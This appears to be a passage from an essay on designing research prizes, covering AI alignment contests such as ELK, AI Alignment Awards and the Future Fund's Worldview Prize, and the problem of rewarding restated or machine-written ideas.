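A funder who pays for partial progress can lose trust by paying too little or too much. If a contest advertises $100,000 and its best entrant gets $5,000, outsiders may suspect that the funder never meant to pay the top prize, since they cannot easily tell whether the entries were weak. Generous awards avoid this suspicion, but they may make the funder appear to have lowered its standards, and readers may mistake an award for an endorsement. Both risks are greater when the contest poses a conceptual problem, because there is no agreed test to show that the judges were right.

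Noah Scales objected to prize money going unpaid when Schukraft asked for questions about Open Philanthropy's plans. Scales wanted the whole advertised sum to go to contestants, even if the funder thought no entry deserved it, and called this "fair and honest". Open Philanthropy paid all six of its prizes in 2023, and then drew complaints about the awards. The organiser acknowledged that the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. One reader was upset that the awards made it look as if Open Philanthropy had become less worried at the worst possible time. Another thought some of the winning essays were weak, and feared that people would add them to reading lists out of deference to a prestigious funder. The judges had stated that they did not endorse every argument, but this evidently did not prevent this reaction.

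### Who should judge

The strongest public criticism of a judging panel came in late 2022, after AI Alignment Awards named Nate Soares, John Wentworth, Richard Ngo and Lauro Langosco as its judges. A commenter called Jan counted only one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among the four. Jan had no doubt that they could judge the contest well, but worried that outside researchers might conclude that the alignment community, despite having hundreds of thousands of dollars, could not find one senior machine-learning researcher to take its ideas seriously.

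Sam Bowman agreed, saying that the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers. He expected the decisions to be fair, but thought the damage to the field's reputation would offset much of the benefit. He was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize and admitted that it raised some of the same concerns, though he thought its partly measurable rubric, larger panel and outside reviewers reduced them.

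The organisers replied that they had chosen panel members who understood the two problems. Langosco was first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and Soares of a foundational paper on corrigibility. The organisers agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel were better, other things being equal, but thought the problems were still too loosely defined for precise grading. They also said the contest was not aimed mainly at established researchers, and that the machine-learning people they had consulted had not found the panel extremely weird. Jan was unconvinced and guessed that more than 60% of the people in Jan's lab would react badly.

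The disagreement is partly about whose trust the contest needed. A newcomer may care most that the judges understand the shutdown problem, while a professor may look first for familiar names. The organisers could have added one or two senior outsiders without removing any judges, and Jan offered to suggest some. The outsiders could have confirmed that the judges followed their own criteria, though the judging would still have been subjective.

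A researcher who had worked on corrigibility was concerned that the judges might be biased. The researcher associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, and wondered how they would treat more modest proposals. The researcher also thought the technical side of corrigibility was mostly solved, contrary to the contest's premise, and volunteered to join the panel. The choice of judges can matter a lot on a conceptual problem, because experts may disagree about whether there is anything left to solve.

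### Conflicts of interest, changed rules and a missing review

Organisers can build trust through small procedural decisions. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 from ARC if he had not sat on its board, and ARC published that amount. This gave him credit and showed that ARC's rule against paying him had cost him money. The rule did not entirely remove the conflict of interest, since ARC's staff still assessed the work of someone who helped to oversee them.

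Soon after AI Alignment Awards launched, a reader found that its official rules and website disagreed about the word limit (1,000 or 500), the number of entries allowed, the judges and the deadline. The organisers explained that they had posted an old version of the rules by mistake, and replaced it. They confirmed a deadline of 1 March 2023 but later moved it to 1 May. An extension helps people who start late but removes an advantage from those who rushed to finish on time. Nobody seems to have objected publicly, perhaps because early entrants could also use the extra two months.

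Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons from the AI Alignment Prize and asked readers to complain if the review did not appear within a month. Several did, and Mowshowitz set a calendar reminder. A reader who later looked through Mowshowitz's posts could not find the review. The lapse was minor for someone running a contest alongside other work, but it left the next organisers with little more than a comment thread to learn from. A commenter thinking about how to spend their own money had asked for this information, including what would have counted as success.

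### The Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, offered graduated prizes of up to $1.5 million for a single piece of analysis, 30 times the top prize in the ELK contest. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange. The contest ended before anyone was paid. It was for arguments about the future of AI rather than alignment methods, but its judges, like ELK's, had no agreed test for a correct answer.

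Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, tied the largest payments to how far an entry changed the fund's own probabilities on questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They described AGI roughly as AI that can do any human job cheaply.

| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
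| If developers build AGI by 2070, loss of control over it will wipe out humanity or drastically limit its future | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Developers will build AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Developers will build AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

Smaller prizes did not depend on these thresholds. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions, and the same for a standard critique of its position. It also promised $50,000 each to the three most informative entries and $15,000 each to at least three more. The fund would therefore have owed at least $195,000 even if no entry changed its mind. Entrants knew this minimum as well as the maximum, which addressed in advance the suspicion that the large prizes were bait.

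The thresholds measured progress using probabilities that Beckstead and colleagues said were Nick Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent the whole team's views. Guy Raveh, a commenter, found it strange to offer so much for changing one person's views instead of persuading many people.

### How much a small change of mind is worth

Nuño Sempere argued in the comments that the fund should pay for every shift in proportion to its size. Suppose one essay lowers the fund's first probability from 15% to 11%, and another lowers it from 11% to 7%. Together they reach the threshold, but if the fund read its rule strictly, it would pay only the second author or neither. If the second essay instead moved the probability back up to 15%, neither author would be paid for crossing a threshold, even though the fund had learned something from both. An author with evidence on both sides would also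 have a reason to present only one side. The fund's small print partly addressed these problems by allowing it to share a prize between entries that crossed a threshold together.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a shift of 10% of the way to a threshold is worth only about 1% as much as reaching it. Suppose a funder splits its budget equally between preparing for AGI to arrive soon and preparing for it to arrive late. If its confidence in one scenario rises from 50% to 51%, it moves 1% of the budget, and each dollar moved does only about 1% more good. A larger change moves more money and increases the good each of those dollars does, so the value rises with the square of the shift. For a $500,000 prize, the two proposals compare with a strict threshold as follows:

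| Distance moved towards the threshold | Paid only at the threshold | Paid in proportion (Sempere) | Paid by value to the funder (Cotton-Barratt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 50% | $0 | $250,000 | $125,000 |
| 100% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |

Cotton-Barratt's reasoning supports partial credit that starts small and rises steeply. It assumes that the benefit comes from changing how a funder spends money now, though Cotton-Barratt accepted that information might also be worth paying for to help with later decisions. Sempere answered that what a funder should reward can differ from what it values, because a rule that pays for information is harder to distort than one that pays for changed minds. For research on an unsolved problem, Cotton-Barratt's figures are probably too low for a result others can build on and about right for one that leads to no further work.

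### Would the fund admit it was wrong?

Beckstead and colleagues recognised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake, so they arranged for the company Good Judgment to choose a panel of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of its largest prizes, the entrant would receive at least $200,000, with at most one such award per question. This is a stronger safeguard than any in the ELK contest or AI Alignment Awards, because outsiders could make the funder pay. But the panel would see only a selection of popular or nominated entries, and superforecasters have shown their skill mainly on short-term questions.

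The fund also warned that it would not read everything, explain individual decisions or hear appeals. A commenter called Finngoeslong said this made them much less likely to put in effort. They said half the winners of an earlier Open Philanthropy contest had attracted almost no attention on the forum. Open Philanthropy found them because it had committed to reading every entry.

Others didn't know what would persuade the fund. Oliver Habryka began writing an entry but felt stuck because he didn't know which considerations mattered most to Beckstead. The writer nostalgebraist wanted evidence that the fund could change its mind, since expert reviewers had already criticised some of the reports it relied on, with little apparent effect. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of those reports, replied that the reviews were more positive than nostalgebraist suggested and that he had answered each one. Yonatan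 Cale worried that entrants would attack arguments the fund did not hold, and that the fund would then treat an unclaimed $1.5 million as strong evidence that it was right.

The contest was due to close after three months. Linch, another commenter, thought this would suit people who had already thought of or written a counterargument, but not those who needed to develop one, and suggested six months or a year. Peter Wildeford proposed that the fund commit to running the contest again if nobody won the largest prizes. The fund reserved the right to change the rules only during the first two weeks, after which it could only clarify them.

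### The money disappears

None of these safeguards protected entrants against the funder's bankruptcy. FTX collapsed in November 2022, about seven weeks into the contest, and the Future Fund's whole team resigned. Beckstead added a note to the prize announcement saying that payment now seemed very unlikely. The team also expected to be unable to honour many of its grants, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

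In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* (2022), Jordan Arel described having already spent a couple of weeks on research for an entry and planning to spend five more. After a reader asked in *Question just to double-check* whether judging would continue, one commenter hoped that other funders would step in. Another replied that the prize was no more important than the fund's other commitments, and that any remaining money should be divided openly among all of them. This answer is uncomfortable for contestants, who do all their work before any payout, whereas a grant recipient may receive at least some of the money before starting. In a footnote to his 2026 essay, Delaney advises funders to hold prize money in a reputable organisation with a very low risk of bankruptcy.

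Open Philanthropy announced a replacement later in November 2022, partly to avoid wasting people's effort. It warned that the prize pool would be smaller, and the eventual total of $225,000 was 15% of the largest single prize the Future Fund had offered. According to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the replacement contest accepted work first published between 23 September 2022, the day the original contest opened, and 31 May 2023. Entrants had over eight months instead of three, and those who had finished early could still compete.

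The replacement contest offered six fixed prizes instead of using probability thresholds, so Open Philanthropy no longer had to say how far an essay had moved anyone's views. When readers asked, the organiser said that the winning entries, taken together, had not moved the judges' views "a ton", and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. Mowshowitz, who did not run this contest, expected most of the effort to be wasted because Open Philanthropy had not said which arguments the judges found useful. One entrant was disappointed that five of the six winning essays seemed to be about AI risk, when the contest had also asked when AGI would arrive. The entrant would have liked to know the judges' preference beforehand.

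Alongside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which participants debated and forecast existential risks. It called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI, though they came from outside the contest. Neither contest can have prompted the tournament, which began in June 2022, before either existed. Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

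### How much the size of the pot matters

The Future Fund's large prizes may still have attracted some good work before the collapse. LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* lists widely read essays by porby, Katja Grace, Steven Byrnes and others. The list does not show which essays the money prompted, and this is known only for porby's, from porby's own account.

In August 2026, a commenter called Austin wrote under Delaney's essay that people who like prizes overestimate the importance of a big pot of money. Austin said the book review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten was very good at finding talented writers, whereas Open Philanthropy's much better-paid contests for new causes and for criticism had produced work that was "not that good". Austin thought organisers should put more effort into approaching potential entrants, making it easy to take part and giving fast feedback. Austin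 had also become less optimistic about essay prizes since the Future Fund's time, but was still interested in other kinds of ambitious prizes.

This is one person's impression of contests with very different tasks. Many more people can write a good book review than a good criticism of a large funder's strategy, and Finngoeslong had praised one of the same Open Philanthropy contests for finding unknown writers. But what entrants said is broadly consistent with it. They asked for a firm deadline, a commitment to read their work and some idea of what would persuade the judges, all of which an organiser can offer without a larger prize. In 2019, Slepnev had guessed that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries and that prestige was the stronger incentive. Chris Leong replied to Austin that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

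## The risk of paying for known ideas in new words

Entrants wanted organisers to read their work and say what would count. An organiser who does both still has to decide whether an entry contains anything new.

A prize that pays only for a full solution pays nothing for a rephrased idea, because the idea still fails. For example, someone might take the old proposal to reward a reporter for varied answers, rename the reporter a "narrator" and enter it for such a prize on ELK. The narrator can still choose its answers at random, so a judge can reject the entry without knowing that the idea is old. A funder who pays for partial progress also needs to know whether the entry adds anything to earlier work, and no judge has read all of that work.

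Restating an old idea also takes little work. If it takes an hour of an entrant's time, worth $50, and the lowest tier pays $5,000, the entrant profits on average whenever judges mistake more than 1% of such entries for progress. If a language model cuts the work to six minutes, that threshold falls to 0.1%. Paying each person only for their best entry barely helps. Someone who submits 20 restatements, each with a 1% chance of winning $5,000, can expect $1,000 if the funder pays for every winning entry and about $910 if it pays only for the best.

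### Four kinds of restatement

Entries that repeat a known idea differ in what they are worth to a funder:

| Kind of entry | What the field gains | What the funder learns about the entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Copying: the entrant takes an idea from a source and hides the fact | Nothing | That they can't be trusted |
| Unknowing rediscovery: the entrant reaches the idea without having seen it | Almost nothing | That they can think of what experts thought of |
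| A known idea stated more precisely | A version that people can test or refute | That they understand the idea well |
| A known idea with a new reason why it fails | A reason to change or abandon an approach | That they can find flaws others missed |

The ELK contest included a good example of added precision. Several winners proposed training reporters for a series of increasingly powerful predictors and rewarding each reporter for differing little from the one before. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) called this closely related to a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

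The view is hard to refute in that form, but ARC could argue against the specific proposal. A stronger predictor might start using a second, quite different way of predicting the world. The reporter would then need a whole new translation to stay honest, and switching to simulating a person could be a smaller change. ARC paid for these entries even though the hope behind them was familiar and the method failed.

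It is often unclear how much an entry adds, because applying an existing intuition to a new problem can be most of the work or very little of it. Sam Marks's idea, which received $20,000, relied on the intuition that an honest reporter's answers should not jump when the world barely changes. ARC noted that Taylor and colleagues had already discussed a similar intuition.

Language models also make it harder to tell copying from rediscovery. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) uses the term "automated plagiarism" for missing credit that results from how a model generates text, whatever the researcher intended. Somebody who submits a model's suggestion may be repeating ideas from a paper they have never heard of, and they can't reliably check because they can't see the model's training data. The judge sees the same text whether the entrant copied it, worked it out alone or got it from a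 model.

### Whether to pay for rediscovery

The best argument for paying is that rediscovery is a sign of ability. A newcomer who independently reaches an idea that took experts months has shown that they understand the problem, and may get further next time. ARC accepted this reasoning in its ELK rules.

The argument against paying for known ideas is that the money and the judges' time produce no new knowledge. Such payouts may also encourage entrants to echo the judges. Judges most easily see the merit of ideas they have had themselves, so those ideas may win more often, and later entrants who study the winners will write more of the same. ARC found that most proposals explored approaches it had already considered, which is some reason for concern. Nearly all the entrants had learned the problem from ARC's own report, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the ideas are natural ones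 than if they had worked from different starting points.

Whether rediscovered ideas are worth paying for depends on what the funder wants. ARC spent $250,000 on 32 ELK prizes. If a quarter of the winning entries contained a new idea (ARC did not publish a figure), each new idea cost about $31,000. A funder looking for capable people would instead count about $7,800 per winner, which is cheap compared with many ways of recruiting. Rediscovery is worth paying for if the funder plans to hire, train or fund the winners afterwards. It is worth much less to a funder that only wants progress on the problem, and less still if its few experts have to stop their own research to judge entries.

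The case for paying also depends on the entrant having done the thinking. If an AI model supplied the idea, the entry is mainly evidence about the model.

### How often machine-written ideas are old

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for borrowed methods in 50 research documents written by language models. Thirty-six were newly written proposals on topics in the experts' own fields. Earlier researchers had selected the other 14 as showcase examples: four proposals from a study by Si and colleagues and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates research.

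| Score | How the method compares with earlier work | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 18% |
| 4 | Combines large parts of two or three earlier papers | 18% |
| 3 | Fairly similar to existing methods, without an exact match | 32% |
| 2 | Slightly similar | 28% |
| 1 | Completely new | 4% |

Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed these scores for 24% of the documents. The 36% in the table includes cases where they could not reach the authors.

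The experts may have overestimated plagiarism because Gupta and Pruthi told them to presume it. Judging by the published scores, source authors responded about 18 documents and lowered six of them to a 2 or 3. The experts therefore overstated borrowing in about a third of the cases that source authors checked. A prize judge who thinks an entry's idea is old should probably let the entrant reply.

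One of the showcased proposals, for measuring how uncertain a language model is, used the term "resonance graph" for what an earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how strongly items are connected. Each step of the proposed method had a counterpart in the earlier paper, and that paper's authors confirmed the match. Expert reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues had not noticed it, and had rated machine-written proposals as more novel than human ones overall. They were asked to score novelty and feasibility, not to search for a source. Prize judges usually read entries in much this way, so a funder might do well to assign one judge only to look for precedents.

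The 24% figure is a poor estimate for current systems because the 36 new proposals came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and newer models are far more capable. Gupta and Pruthi also had no human-written documents for comparison, so their study can't show that people restate old ideas less often.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) checked how much proposals by the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash overlapped with papers published up to 2025, and did the same for 1,136 human papers from 2026. The human papers overlapped more, and they repeated an earlier approach or research plan many times more often. *IdeaTaste* cautions that this does not make the model's proposals more original, because some of the human papers come from groups continuing their own work. Alexander Turner's successive prizewinning posts on side effects might also score badly on this measure, although each one moved the research forward.

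### Finding the source

A judge who suspects that an idea is old still has to find its source. Gupta and Pruthi had a model reword 480 papers as new proposals, then tested whether software could detect the copying. Two language models recognised about 89% of the matches when given a proposal and its source side by side. Their success fell to 51% and 69% when they had to find the source through an academic search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it was tested on.

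Search has improved since then. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find the sources of 200 articles in a collection of 100,000. A language model had written each article by merging two to four papers. The best team's system listed 85% of the sources in its top ten results and 96% in its top hundred, while ordinary keyword search listed 58% in its top ten. The winning team searched for one sentence at a time, which worked better than searching for longer passages, and a prize judge could easily do the same.

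These articles were easier to trace than many contest entries would be, because the organisers had selected articles with recoverable traces of their sources, and because technical terms from physics and computer science often survive rewording. An alignment proposal about diamonds and robbers may share no unusual words with a blog post describing the same idea, and if the idea was only ever discussed in conversation, there is no text to search.

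A strict check can also reject good work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, disguised 95 papers as 380 proposals and ran them through the novelty checks that automated research systems use. They then removed the source papers from the reference list, so the proposals should have passed. They also tested 400 machine-generated ideas that did not appear in earlier papers but that researchers later published, at least in part.

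| Novelty check | Disguised papers rejected, of 380 | Still rejected without the source | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' check | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| The AI Scientist's check | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent's check | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check from Si and colleagues caught every disguised idea mainly because it rejected almost everything. ClaimNov splits a proposal into a few claims, compares each with claims in earlier papers, and judges the proposal as a whole. When Liu and colleagues made it reject any proposal with a central claim that was already known, it rejected 57% of the ideas that researchers later published. Most new work includes some known ideas, so a contest should not disqualify an entry because one part is already known.

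ClaimNov's results come from favourable conditions. For the disguised papers, it had to compare each proposal with a list of at most 20 papers that included the source, which is much easier than finding the source in the whole literature. The same model wrote the disguises and gave the verdicts.

### When text is cheap and screening is not

Text that takes little effort to produce can strain a system that relies on experts' time. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

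Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time. Gault (2026) quotes him as saying that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv also complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several articles. Partial credit gives contest entrants a similar reason to split their work, unless the funder caps each person's winnings.

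Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. One month of data is too little to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it. But the total can still rise under a per-author cap if more people submit.

Contest judges have a harder job than arXiv's moderators because they also have to rank papers and decide what each is worth. One person would need nearly nine working weeks to read the 708 papers entered for the ARC-AGI prize in 2026, at half an hour each. A cap on entries would have saved the ELK judges some work, but it would also have stopped people from trying several unrelated ideas, which the contest allowed.

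### What each remedy catches and misses

Funders have several ways to discourage restatement, and each leaves a gap.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A public list of known ideas and objections | Ideas on the list, often before anyone submits them | Unpublished ideas, and listed ideas in a convincing disguise |
| One award per idea | Repeats within the contest | Ideas that are older than the contest |
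| A novelty condition for upper tiers only | The most expensive mistakes | Restatements that win the lowest tier |
| A required statement of what is new | Entries whose authors can't name a contribution | Honest ignorance and false statements |
| A small fixed sum for rediscovery | Overpayment for old ideas | Copying that looks like rediscovery |

A public list saves the most judging time because entrants can check their own proposals against it. ARC's list was especially useful because it gave objections as well as ideas, and an objection to a method still applies when the method is renamed. ARC kept the list current by adding counterexamples during the contest. But somebody has to write down what the experts know, including the ideas they dropped too early to publish.

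ARC named 15 eligible people or teams as winners for the idea of making a reporter useful to a second AI. Paying only one award per idea would have saved $70,000 at the $5,000 minimum. But the other 14 would have received nothing for equally good work, and their versions were not identical. A one-award rule also requires judges to decide when two ideas are the same, which ARC found hard even for two counterexamples with the same structure.

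If only the upper tiers require novelty, judges can search most carefully where the most money is at stake. A judge might spend a day looking for precedents to a $50,000 entry, but that would make no sense for a $1,000 one. ARC required that a $50,000 proposal be one it had not considered. This is much easier to check than whether anyone has published the idea, but judges could still pay the top prize for a published idea that was new to them.

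A contest could require each entrant to state the closest earlier work they know and the one claim they believe is new, so that the judge has a specific claim to look up. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this would help. Giving ClaimNov's final judge a claim-by-claim comparison, instead of only summaries of similar papers, cut its wrongful rejections from 11.8% to 1.5%. However, a language model can write a plausible statement as easily as it writes an entry. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to cite sources for their proposals, the models mostly named a few well-known papers. ARC's 2026 contest requires entrants to disclose their use of language models, which would help a judge decide how far to trust the statement, but not whether the idea is old.

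ARC's $1,000 honorable mentions worked roughly like a fixed sum for rediscovery, since some went to the best entries that a listed counterexample defeated. They made up only about 9% of what ARC paid. A fixed sum also spares judges from grading old ideas against one another. But $1,000 is a lot for six minutes' work, and copying would be profitable if judges let through more than one such entry in 200. A funder could guard against this by paying only after a short call in which the entrant answers an objection they have not seen. Someone who merely passed on a model's idea would probably struggle to defend it. The call takes an expert's time, but only for entries the funder already wants to pay for.
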